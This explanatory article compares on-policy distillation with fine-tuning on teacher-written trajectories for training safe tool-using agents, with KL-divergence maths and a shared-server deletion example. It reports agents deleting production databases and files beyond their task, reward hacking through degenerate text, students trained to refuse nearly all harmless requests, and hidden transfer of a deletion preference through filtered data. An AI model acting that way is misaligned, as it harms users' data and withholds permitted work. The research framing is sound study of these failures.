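# Training a Safe Agent from a Safe Teacher: On-Policy Distillation versus Fine-Tuning on Teacher-Written Trajectories

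## What are the two ways to train an agent from a safe teacher?

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. Developers have mostly used it to move the abilities of a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. It can also teach safe behavior, such as refusing to help with a crime or checking with a person before doing something that can't be undone. In one method, the teacher writes examples of good behavior and the student learns to reproduce them. In the other, the student acts and the teacher scores each piece of text it produces. Most safety research on both methods has used models that answer a question in a single reply, but companies now also let models operate software on their own, where an unsafe step can destroy files.

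### Agents, policies and trajectories

A language model agent is a language model with access to tools, which are programs it can call to search the web, run shell commands or change files. In the loop Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model writes a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, the surrounding software runs the tool and appends the output to the text, and the model continues writing from there. A turn is one model response and the tool output that follows it. *ATOD* (2026), a paper on distilling multi-turn agents, treats the turn as the unit of commitment because the environment responds only after the model completes its response.

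An agent's language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. At each step, the model takes in the prefix, which is everything in the record so far, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. The software draws one token, adds it to the prefix, and repeats the step. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation is called a policy. For a language model, the situation is the prefix and the action is the next token. When an agent decides to delete a folder, its model has generated perhaps twenty tokens in a row that spell out a delete command.

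The full record of one run is a trajectory, and a trajectory that a model produces by acting for itself is a rollout of that model. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has a compact notation for it, $\tau = (x, y_1, o_1, \ldots, y_M, o_M)$, where $x$ is the request, $y_m$ the model's response in turn $m$, and $o_m$ the tool's reply. The probability of the whole run splits into two products:

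$$\Pr(\tau \mid x) = \Big[\prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] \cdot \Big[\prod_{m} E(o_m \mid h_m)\Big]$$

The first product runs over the tokens $a_t$ that the model wrote, each with its prefix $s_t$. The second runs over the environment's replies, where $E$ is the probability that the environment gives reply $o_m$ after $h_m$, everything in the record before that reply. Training can change only the first product. A chat answer is the special case with one response and no tool replies, and a finding about refusals in chat may not hold thirty turns into an agent's run.

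### The shared server

Suppose an agent is asked to free disk space on a server that several teams use. It lists the largest directories and finds a folder of old backups that belongs to another team and that the request does not mention. The safe teacher asks whether it can delete the backups and waits for the answer. The student, before any safety training, usually issues the delete command. In a second version, the prefix already includes the student's deletion of one such folder. The student should now stop and report what it removed, but it is more likely to continue down the list.

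Deletion makes a good test because an agent almost always has another option. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) chose it for their experiments in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* because it is irreversible, working agents often have permission to do it, and tasks rarely require it. Their simulated agents could always archive a file or flag it for review instead.

Real agents have made the same kind of mistake. The OECD's AI incident entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 erased a rental-management platform's production database and backups during a routine task. A 30-hour outage followed. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that the hosting company later restored the data. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6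 had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when it ran with full access and no sandbox. The system card for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, comes closest to the server example. It warns that an instruction as plain as "clean the folder" can hide a destructive command, and reports that OpenAI's Codex models were more likely to attempt such actions after they encountered a user's own edits during a run.

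### The teacher writes and the student copies

The first method is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, on trajectories that the teacher wrote. Someone collects a set of tasks, the server clean-up among them, and runs the teacher on each one with real or simulated tools. A filter usually removes the runs that went wrong, and what remains is a fixed file of text. Training then goes through the file and, at each token the teacher wrote, raises the probability that the student gives to that token. With a mask $m_t$ that equals 1 for the teacher's tokens and 0 for everything else, the quantity to minimize is

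$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \,\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The mask matters because much of an agent's trajectory is tool output, such as directory listings and error messages. Lambert explains that without the mask, the student would learn to predict this output, which it never has to generate. The tool output stays in the prefix, so the student can still learn to ask about the backups after a listing that shows another team's name.

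This kind of training is off-policy, meaning the student learns from text that its current policy did not produce. Text from an earlier version of the student also counts as off-policy. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with ThinkSafe, in which a model writes safe answers under an instruction to refuse and then trains on a filtered set of them. The paper classifies ThinkSafe as off-policy because the examples stay fixed while the model changes.

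SFT needs only the teacher's finished text, so the teacher can be a commercial model behind an interface that hides its probabilities. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning beyond Teacher* that distillation often takes the form of SFT because a teacher's full output distribution is hard to get, and sometimes impossible. Developers can also read the training data before training starts. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes SFT on teacher-written tool use as a common first stage before reinforcement learning.

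### The student acts and the teacher scores

In on-policy distillation (OPD), the student, rather than the teacher, carries out the server task, including the tool calls. The teacher then reads the student's rollout and computes the probability it would have given each token after the same prefix. Training makes a token more likely where the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and less likely where it is lower. Suppose the student reaches the backups and writes a delete command. The teacher would have asked first, so it gives the command's opening tokens a tiny probability, and the update makes the student less likely to write them. The updated student then produces new rollouts. The training is called on-policy because the text always comes from the student's current policy.

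In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026), a frozen teacher scores the student's tokens given the complete history. Tool replies serve as context and carry no loss, as in SFT, and so do user messages. The researchers record whether each task succeeded, but only for monitoring. In this form of OPD, a student that cleans up the server gets no reward for the disk space it frees, and training only moves it toward what the teacher would have written.

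*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains the difference with chess. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster play strong moves in positions a novice seldom reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a teacher grade each of the novice's own moves. Grading also takes little compute, because the teacher processes the student's rollout in a single pass instead of generating it.

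OPD has requirements that SFT does not. The teacher has to return probabilities and stay available throughout training, and in the plain version it has to share the student's token vocabulary. The student also needs an environment to act in. A student that usually deletes will also delete during training, so the server should be a disposable copy.

The two methods differ in who writes the prefix and in what the student has to match, and researchers have varied these separately. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) describes a method where the teacher writes the prefix but the student trains against the teacher's probabilities. In *Persistent Teacher Anchoring*, the student proposes each stretch of text and the teacher accepts or corrects it during the run. Generalized knowledge distillation, a training objective from 2023, mixes fixed examples with student rollouts. Developers also use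 the methods in sequence. Thinking Machines first fine-tuned its mathematics student on teacher-generated answers to 400,000 prompts, then applied on-policy distillation.

### Where a safe teacher comes from

Both methods need a teacher that already behaves well. The obvious candidate is a stronger model that its developers have aligned, meaning trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. For SafeChain, one of the baselines in Fu and colleagues' experiments, a model with 70 billion parameters wrote 40,000 safe reasoning traces. The student learns such a teacher's style of reasoning along with its caution. Fu and colleagues partly attribute the "safety tax", the loss of general reasoning ability that often follows safety training, to the mismatch between the teacher's style and the student's own.

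A copy of the student can also serve as the teacher if it is given a safety prompt. Fu and colleagues freeze the copy and show it a privileged context, which is extra instructions that the student in training never sees. One context steers the copy to refuse harmful requests, and another keeps it helpful on harmless ones to guard against over-refusal. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses a written safety policy as the privileged context. On the server, the policy might be "ask the owner before deleting anything you did not create", and the student would learn to ask without being shown the policy.

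A prompted copy's safety depends on its prompt. To choose among 30 candidate prompts, Fu and colleagues measured the share of harmful requests on which each one turned the frozen model's unsafe answer into a safe one. They used three of the prompts in training, with shares between 9% and 78%. In each of three models, a higher share always went with a less harmful student, but three prompts per model is limited evidence.

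A newer kind of teacher is a model whose makers built safety into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web text. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its makers rephrased moderately unsafe web pages into safer text and turned the worst ones into refusal dialogues and educational articles. The model is otherwise weak, averaging 27.42% on three tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. A student of the same size that learned from it by OPD averaged 48.20% on the same tests. SafeLM-1.7B was also the teacher for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so a safe teacher can be much smaller than its student. Shang and colleagues argue for this kind of teacher partly because the safety of a prompted copy limits what its student can learn.

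These experiments all concern models that answer in a single reply. Dang and colleagues studied agents, and their results are a reason to test a teacher's behavior before trusting its trajectories. They trained a teacher to prefer deletion, had it write trajectories for harmless tasks such as listing directories, and removed every trajectory that contained a destructive word or tool, so reading the rest would not have revealed the teacher's preference. After SFT on the remaining trajectories, students chose a destructive action first on 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the same model without that training. Individual training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

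### Why the choice matters for safety

Much of what a safe teacher does is ordinary work that the student can already do. The behavior worth teaching takes up little text and occurs at particular moments. Fu and colleagues measured this in chat by comparing a small model's token probabilities with and without a safety prompt on 500 harmful requests. The probabilities differed most in the first ten tokens of the answer, where words like "Sure" and "Certainly" appear, and the difference faded after about the thirtieth token.

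In an agent's run, the decisive moment may come much later. If the clean-up takes 40 turns of 200 tokens each, and the question about the backups takes 30 tokens, the question supplies fewer than 0.4% of the terms in the SFT loss. Each of those terms has the same weight as any token in a routine directory listing command. OPD trains the student most strongly where it disagrees with the teacher, which on this server is mostly at the delete command. Whether training the student not to delete also teaches it to ask depends on the direction of the KL divergence, which measures the gap between the two models.

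Both methods need training tasks in which the agent could do harm. If no task contains another team's files, for example, the teacher never has a reason to ask about deleting them, and the student never has a chance to delete them. When OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with reinforcement learning, it created such situations by having a simulated user make conflicting edits during the model's runs, and it rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

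The second version of the server example shows the difference between the methods more clearly. A safe teacher does not delete the first folder, so its trajectories almost never contain a prefix where the damage is already done, unless a developer stages one. Student rollouts contain such prefixes from the start of training, and the teacher scores whatever the student writes next. Those scores help only if the teacher would stop and report the damage when given a history it would never have produced.

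| Method | Who writes the trajectory | What the teacher must supply | What signal the student gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher trajectories | The teacher, before training starts | Finished text | The teacher's own token as the right answer at each position, all with equal weight |
| On-policy distillation | The student, afresh as training goes on | Probabilities for the student's tokens, throughout training | A score on each token it wrote, up or down according to the gap between teacher and student |

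## How does a teacher score the student's own rollouts?

At each prefix in a rollout, on-policy distillation narrows the gap between the student's token probabilities and the teacher's. The usual measure of that gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$, and it equals zero only when the distributions match. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result. Forward KL puts the teacher's distribution first, and reverse KL puts the student's first. The choice between them matters most for actions the student seldom takes.

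### Generalized knowledge distillation

Two papers established the method for language models. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard et al., 2023) introduced generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), and *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong et al., 2023) reached a similar idea through reinforcement learning. Both drew on imitation learning, which trains machines to copy an expert. In one imitation learning technique, the learner acts, the expert shows what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers. In GKD, the answers are the teacher's token probabilities.

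For a text $\tau$ with $L$ tokens, GKD averages the gap between the two models over all positions:

$$\bar D_\theta(\tau)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the student, and $s_t$ the prefix before token $t$. $D$ can be any divergence, including forward KL, reverse KL, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which falls between them. The training objective mixes two sources of text:

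$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GKD}}(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{fixed data}}\big[\bar D_\theta(\tau)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{student}}\big[\bar D_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

At each training step, with probability $\lambda$ (the student-data fraction), the student writes answers to a batch of prompts. Otherwise, the program takes a batch of prompts and answers from the fixed data. Both models then compute next-token probabilities at each position in the text, the program averages $D$ over the positions, and a gradient step updates the student to lower that average.

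The student's parameters affect this loss by setting the student's probabilities at each prefix and by determining which prefixes it reaches. GKD's gradient accounts only for the first effect and treats the sampled text as fixed data. On the server, a bad deletion therefore lowers the probability of the delete command where the student wrote it, but not of the earlier step that took the student into that directory. Agarwal and colleagues argue that ignoring the second effect makes training stable and computationally efficient, because each update works much like ordinary supervised learning.

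Ordinary distillation on fixed data is the case where $\lambda=0$ and $D$ is forward KL. SFT is a noisier version of the same case. It replaces the teacher's full distribution with one that puts all its weight on the token the teacher wrote, so the forward KL at that position becomes $-\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, the SFT loss. Averaged over many teacher samples, the two losses differ only by the entropy of the teacher's distribution (a measure of how spread out it is), which does not depend on the student. Agarwal and colleagues also fit ImitKD and f-distill into this scheme, each with half of its text from the student.

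| $\lambda$ | Divergence | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forward KL | Supervised distillation on fixed text (SFT, if the teacher's written token is the only target) |
| 0.5 | Forward KL | ImitKD |
| 0.5 | Total variation distance | f-distill |
| 1 | Forward KL | On-policy distillation as the GKD paper first defines it |
| 1 | Reverse KL | The most common form of OPD today |

Agarwal and colleagues tested GKD with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. Fully on-policy GKD improved the initial student 2.1 times as much as the older distillation methods on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on grade-school arithmetic. On summarization, on-policy training with 5% of the prompts and no reference summaries beat supervised distillation with the whole dataset. The best divergence depended on the task. None of the tasks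 involved tools or measured safety.

GKD can also include a task reward. The training objective gives weight $\alpha$ to matching the teacher's probabilities and $1-\alpha$ to the reward. Agarwal and colleagues used this to train a summarizer that was more consistent with its source documents than its own teacher. On the server, the reward could be for freeing disk space, while the teacher's probabilities pull the student toward asking first.

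### MiniLLM and credit for later tokens

Gu and colleagues minimized the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over complete answers, so their gradient has to account for the sampling that GKD ignores. They derived it with policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning that makes a choice more likely when it earned a high reward. The reward for each token is a log ratio,

$$A_t=\log\frac{p_t^{T}}{p_t^{\theta}},$$

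where $p_t^{T}$ and $p_t^{\theta}$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give the token $a_t$ after the prefix $s_t$. The reward is positive when the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does. Each token then receives the sum of the rewards from its own position to the end of the answer, $R_t=A_t+A_{t+1}+\dots+A_T$. A delete command on the server would share in the blame for everything the student wrote after it.

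This caused three problems. The sums varied widely between samples. Small students sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. And because long answers tended to get low sums, students drifted toward short or empty ones. Gu and colleagues computed the immediate part of each reward exactly, by summing over the vocabulary. To suppress degenerate text, they drew each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities. They also divided the later rewards by the number of tokens left. With these changes, their students beat the standard distillation baselines on all five instruction-following datasets. Agarwal and colleagues consider the need for these fixes a drawback of MiniLLM and describe GKD as simpler and more stable.

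Later theory identified a problem with particular importance for safety. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove that sequence-level training like MiniLLM's behaves as if the teacher had different preferences. At a prefix $s$, the student moves toward a tilted teacher,

$$\tilde\pi_T(v\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_T(v\mid s)\,e^{-K(s,v)},$$

where $K(s,v)$ is the reverse KL between the two models' continuations after token $v$. Tokens gain weight when the models agree about what follows them. Suppose the teacher prefers to help with a harmless request with probability 0.9 and to refuse with probability 0.1. If the models differ by 5 units of KL after a helpful opening and by 0.5 after a refusal, the tilted teacher refuses with probability 0.91.

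Strauss and colleagues found this effect in chat models. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into one with 1.7 billion parameters. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, a dataset for testing refusals. After sequence-level training, the student refused nearly all of them, while students trained token by token did not have the problem. Refusals tend to be short and alike, which would make it easy for the two models to agree on them. An agent could learn to abandon the server clean-up for the same reason, but Strauss and colleagues did not test this. They also describe conditions under which the bias toward future agreement may help.

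### The score on a single token

Most current implementations use a simpler form that looks at each token alone. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, place it and MiniLLM's form on one scale with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The update for token $t$ is

$$\Big(\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}A_{t'}\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

With $\gamma=0$, each token is credited only with its own score $A_t$, while $\gamma=1$ adds the scores of all later tokens. Thinking Machines calls larger values of $\gamma$ more mathematically correct but uses zero because larger values did not improve its results.

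In the server example, the student reaches the folder of backups and writes the token "delete". The student had given this token a probability of 0.999, and the teacher gives it 0.1. The score is

$$A=\log 0.1-\log 0.999=-2.303+0.001\approx-2.30$$

The negative score makes "delete" less likely at this prefix. If the student had given "list" a probability of 0.90 and the teacher 0.95, the score would be +0.05, and the update would barely change the student.

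The training program records the student's probability for each token during the rollout, gets the teacher's probability for the same tokens, and subtracts the logarithms. A standard reinforcement learning update then uses the differences in place of a reward. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) writes out this update, which multiplies each difference by the ratio between the student's current probability for the token and its probability when it wrote the rollout. The update clips this ratio so that one batch cannot move the student too far. According to Thinking Machines, if a program already penalizes a student for drifting away from a reference model, changing one line to make the teacher the reference is enough.

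Whether the one-token score is biased depends on the objective. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, note that the log ratio on a sampled token is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL at that prefix, meaning it is correct on average. Fu, Huang and colleagues compare the score with the gradient for whole sequences, where it is biased because it leaves out a token's effect on later ones, but has lower variance. Under their assumptions, the worst-case variance grows with the square of the rollout's length for the one-token score ($\gamma=0$) and with the fourth power for the sequence-level estimator. In a toy navigation experiment, larger values of $\gamma$ generally gave noisier gradients, and at $\gamma=1$ the trained policy drifted instead of heading for its target. The lower variance is a strong argument for using the one-token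 score on long agent runs.

### Scoring several candidates at each position

A negative score, such as -2.30 on "delete", makes the student less likely to write that token but doesn't specify a replacement. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of sampled-token scoring. The probability that "delete" loses goes mostly to whatever the student already ranks next. If that is "purge", the student has to sample "purge" and get a low score for it too before the update helps.

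Full-vocabulary scoring compares the two models on every token at each position, so the teacher's preference for "ask" affects the score even when the student wrote "delete". This requires storing or transmitting a probability for every vocabulary token at every position, which takes a lot of memory or bandwidth for long rollouts. Top-k scoring is a compromise that keeps only $k$ candidates per position and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.

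The rule for choosing candidate tokens matters for safety. Li and colleagues use the student's $k$ most likely tokens, while Fu, Huang and colleagues use the teacher's. If "ask" is the teacher's most likely token but the student ranks it 200th, only the teacher's top 16 tokens include it.

LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles*, a post about adding the method to a training framework, describes how extra candidates increase the number of scores requested from the teacher. The first version asked the teacher to score every candidate from the entire response at every position. For 8,000 tokens with 16 candidates each, that could mean up to about a billion scores. The current version requests scores only for each position's own candidates, 128,000 in total.

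Experiments differ on how much the additional candidates help. On mathematics problems, Li and colleagues found that sampled-token scoring did about as well as top-k scoring with $k$ at 4, 16 or 64. Only $k=1$ was clearly worse, because it scores only the student's most likely token, which can change with small changes in the student. Fu, Huang and colleagues found a larger difference. Their student's average on five mathematics tests rose from 28.2 to 36.4 with sampled-token scoring and to 41.7 with the teacher's top candidates. The teacher scored 56.0.

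Formatting explains much of that gap. Fu, Huang and colleagues' student sometimes split the marker that opens its reasoning into different tokens than the teacher would, so the teacher gave a low probability to text that meant the same thing. When the researchers excluded the problematic special tokens, sampled-token scoring reached 40.7. Li and colleagues' student and teacher probably had fewer such differences, because the teacher was made from the student by reinforcement learning.

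Fu, Huang and colleagues also trained on ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent does household tasks over many turns. The untrained student succeeded on 21.9% of tasks. Sampled-token scoring raised this to 90.6%, and scoring with the teacher's top candidates raised it to 95.3%, equal to the teacher. So the method can work over several turns of action, although ALFWorld measures success, not safety.

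### Scoring a run with tool calls

In an agent's run, tool replies give the teacher context but carry no loss, as in SFT. The teacher's probability for a token in turn 12 can depend on the directory listing from turn 3, but the listing itself gets no score. With the mask $m_t$ now equal to 1 for the student's tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t\,A_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

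where training treats the scores $A_t$ as constants. Padding, the filler that makes rollouts of different lengths fit in one batch, also has a mask of 0.

The mathematics supports leaving the tool replies out. If the student and the teacher face the same server, the environment's reply probabilities $E$ are the same for both, and they cancel in the ratio between the two probabilities of a run:

$$\log\frac{\Pr_\theta(\tau\mid x)}{\Pr_T(\tau\mid x)}=\sum_t m_t\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_T(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

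A directory listing contributes nothing to the difference between the two agents.

The table follows a short stretch of the server run, with invented probabilities.

| Part of the rollout | Student | Teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the command that lists directories | 0.95 | 0.90 | -0.05 |
| The directory listing | – | – | none (tool reply) |
| "delete" | 0.999 | 0.10 | -2.30 |
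| First token of the folder's path | 0.98 | 0.97 | -0.01 |
| The server's confirmation | – | – | none (tool reply) |
| First token of "Freed 40 GB" | 0.90 | 0.88 | -0.02 |
| Filler at the end | – | – | none (padding) |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the token "delete". Once the student has written it, the teacher, like the student, assigns high probability to a path coming next and, after the files are gone, to a report of the space they took up.

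### A wrong answer with almost no penalty

Thinking Machines published an example of this pattern. A student with 4 billion parameters was given a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer was zero because they melt. The student treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters that answers the question correctly, penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It gave the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

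This is useful for teaching because the penalty falls where the reasoning went wrong. It also means that a low penalty on a token doesn't show that the token is right. An agent's cheerful report after a harmful deletion could get a low penalty for the same reason.

The same post calls reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low KL always corresponds to behavior that is likely under the teacher. This holds when the KL is zero at every prefix the student can reach, because the student then acts exactly as the teacher would. But training stops before the KL reaches zero, and a low average can then hide a large disagreement on a single token. Suppose the models agree on every token of an 8,000-token server run except "delete", where the penalty is 2.30. The average penalty is only about 0.0003 per token, but the student still deletes the backups almost every time it reaches them.

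The broad version of the claim also has direct counterexamples. Gu and colleagues found that the teacher gave high scores to repeated phrases, and called this reward hacking. Fu, Huang and colleagues show a student stuck in a loop while the teacher agrees with it on the repeated tokens. Such failures are more of a concern in long runs. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, the average score carried some information about whether a whole answer was right. With either of two teachers, a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one about three times in four.

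The claim is also only relative to the teacher. A teacher that tends to delete, like the one Dang and colleagues built, would give "delete" a good score.

### What the method needs

For each token, sampled-token scoring needs the teacher to return one probability, and full-vocabulary scoring needs the whole distribution. Companies that sell access to closed models often provide neither, but any open-weight model can serve as the teacher because developers can run it themselves.

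When the two models have different token vocabularies, the training program has to align their tokens. Niu and colleagues do this with a program that goes through the student's tokens and the teacher's tokens in parallel and marks each place where both sequences have covered the same text. Each model has its own way of splitting the chunk between two marks into tokens. The program compares the chunk's total log-probability under each model and divides the difference among the student's tokens, giving larger shares to tokens with lower probability under the student.

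Suppose the student splits "delete" into "del", with probability 0.6, and "ete", with probability 0.9, while the teacher has a single token for the word, with probability 0.1. The word's log-probability is -0.62 for the student and -2.30 for the teacher. The method divides the difference of -1.69 between the student's two tokens in proportion to their log-probabilities, which gives -1.40 for "del" and -0.29 for "ete". Niu and colleagues used this method to distill Qwen3-8B into a Llama model. After SFT, the student averaged 35.1 on six tests of mathematics, science and code. On-policy distillation raised the average to 40.7, while two earlier methods for distilling between models with different vocabularies reached 35.7 and 35.9.

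Thinking Machines points out that the one-token score does not require a finished rollout, so the student can train on partial rollouts. An agent still has to wait for each tool reply before writing its next turn.

Finally, the teacher can't be too different from the student. Li and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student with two teachers of similar ability in mathematics. When the teacher was a version of the student that had gone through more reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. When the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that was slightly better at mathematics, the student did not improve at all. The student's and teacher's lists of most likely tokens overlapped more and more during the successful run, but the overlap stayed flat during the failed one.

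If a student's outputs are far from the teacher's, SFT can bring them closer. Li et al. fine-tuned a student on 200,000 teacher-written answers before on-policy distillation, and it did better throughout training than a student that skipped this step. Agarwal et al. and Gu et al. also began with fine-tuned students, because a teacher's scores are useful only if the text is good enough.

Distillation between closely matched models can also make the student worse. When Li and colleagues took a model that had improved through reinforcement learning and used its earlier version as the teacher, the student lost almost exactly what it had gained. This loss is not inevitable, since Shang and colleagues' student stayed well ahead of its weak but safe teacher on general tests. The risk is still a reason to check a student's abilities after it learns safety from a weaker model.

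### Results and cost

The best-known compute figures come from mathematics. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from teacher-written text, and trained it further with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. AIME'24 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
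|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave a better model than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the computing time. The table does not show how much computing time it would have taken to reach 74.4% with more teacher-written text.

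Thinking Machines estimated how much compute on-policy distillation saves compared with SFT. Its student reached 60% on AIME'24 after SFT on 400,000 prompts, and on-policy distillation then raised that to 70% in about 150 training steps. By extending a trend line from its own results, Thinking Machines estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On that basis, on-policy distillation used 9 times less compute if the teacher's text already existed and about 30 times less if someone had to generate it. Nobody ran SFT on 2 million prompts, so both ratios depend on the trend continuing. They also assume that a teacher with 32 billion parameters did the scoring, although the actual run used one with 8 billion, which worked slightly better.

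Two other results are closer to safety training because they transfer a habit rather than a skill. LMSYS used a teacher that had learned to solve mathematics problems with short reasoning, and a student that wrote about 18,700 tokens per answer. LMSYS gave no reward for correct answers. After the first update, the student's answers were mostly 5,500 to 6,700 tokens long, and its accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.5%.

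Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and chat, which lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents. A developer might restore a student's lost caution in the same way, with an earlier and safer version as the teacher, but this experiment measured only instruction following.

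None of these cost figures includes tool calls. LMSYS reports that student rollouts are already its largest expense, ahead of teacher scoring, and an agent's waits on a real or simulated server would add to that expense.

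## How do forward and reverse KL treat an action the student rarely takes?

Suppose the student on the shared server has just found the other team's backups, and its next token can only be "ask" or "delete". The teacher gives "ask" a probability of 0.9, and the student gives it 0.001. At this prefix $s$, forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so "ask" dominates the sum, which is 5.89 nats. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so "delete" dominates, and the sum is 2.29 nats. Both losses are large, but they change the student at very different speeds.

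### The push toward asking

A language model first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Training moves each logit against its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that logit. For the logit $z_v$ of token $v$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{forward KL}}{\partial z_v}=\pi_\theta(v\mid s)-\pi_T(v\mid s)$$

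$$\frac{\partial\,\text{reverse KL}}{\partial z_v}=\pi_\theta(v\mid s)\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid s)}{\pi_T(v\mid s)}-\text{reverse KL}\right]$$

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) uses the same expressions to work out how one training step changes a token's probability.

For "ask", the forward gradient is 0.001 − 0.9 = −0.899. The bracket in the reverse gradient is −6.80 − 2.29 = −9.09, which reflects a strong disagreement between the models, but multiplying it by the student's probability of 0.001 leaves −0.0091. Both gradients make asking more likely, and the forward gradient is about 99 times as large.

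With only two tokens, the gradient on "delete" is equal in size and opposite in sign to the gradient on "ask". So reverse KL is also slow to train away a harmful action that the student takes almost every time, even though the loss there is high. The difference between forward and reverse KL shrinks once the student begins to ask. With small steps on these two logits alone, reverse KL takes about 14 times as many steps as forward KL to make the two actions equally likely.

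Those figures assume that the training program compares the full distributions. Scoring only the sampled token follows the reverse KL gradient only on average. Before multiplying by the step size, a rollout in which the student writes "delete" raises the "ask" logit by 0.0023, while one in which it writes "ask" raises it by 6.80. About three quarters of the average increase therefore comes from the one rollout in a thousand in which the student asks. If 256 rollouts reach this prefix, the probability that the student asks in at least one is $1-0.999^{256}\approx 0.23$, so most batches contain no example of asking. If the student's probability of asking were one in a million, about one batch in 4,000 would contain an example.

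### Why SFT behaves like forward KL

SFT can make an action more likely even if the student never tries it, because the teacher's trajectories supply the action. Suppose the training file contains this prefix many times. Where the teacher wrote "ask", the SFT gradient on the "ask" logit is 0.001 − 1 = −0.999. Where the teacher wrote "delete", it is +0.001. The teacher writes "ask" with probability 0.9 and "delete" with probability 0.1, so the average gradient is −0.899, which is exactly the forward KL gradient.

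The same holds at every prefix in the teacher's runs, because the two losses differ on average only by the teacher's entropy. The blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* recommends SFT for "cold-start" tasks, where the output must change drastically.

A real file can differ from the teacher's average behavior in two ways. If a developer filters out every run with a deletion, only runs where the teacher asks remain, so the student learns a stricter rule than the teacher follows. The file can also miss a rare action by chance. If the teacher takes an action 5% of the time at a prefix that occurs 20 times in the file, there is a 36% chance that the file has no example of the action at that prefix.

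### Whose prefixes, and which direction?

Descriptions of SFT and on-policy distillation (OPD) often conflate who writes the prefixes with which KL direction is used. SFT pairs teacher prefixes with forward KL, and OPD usually pairs student prefixes with reverse KL, but the other two pairings also exist. Agarwal and colleagues trained on fixed text with reverse KL, and *EOPSA* (2026) uses forward KL on student rollouts to train safer models by self-distillation.

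| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
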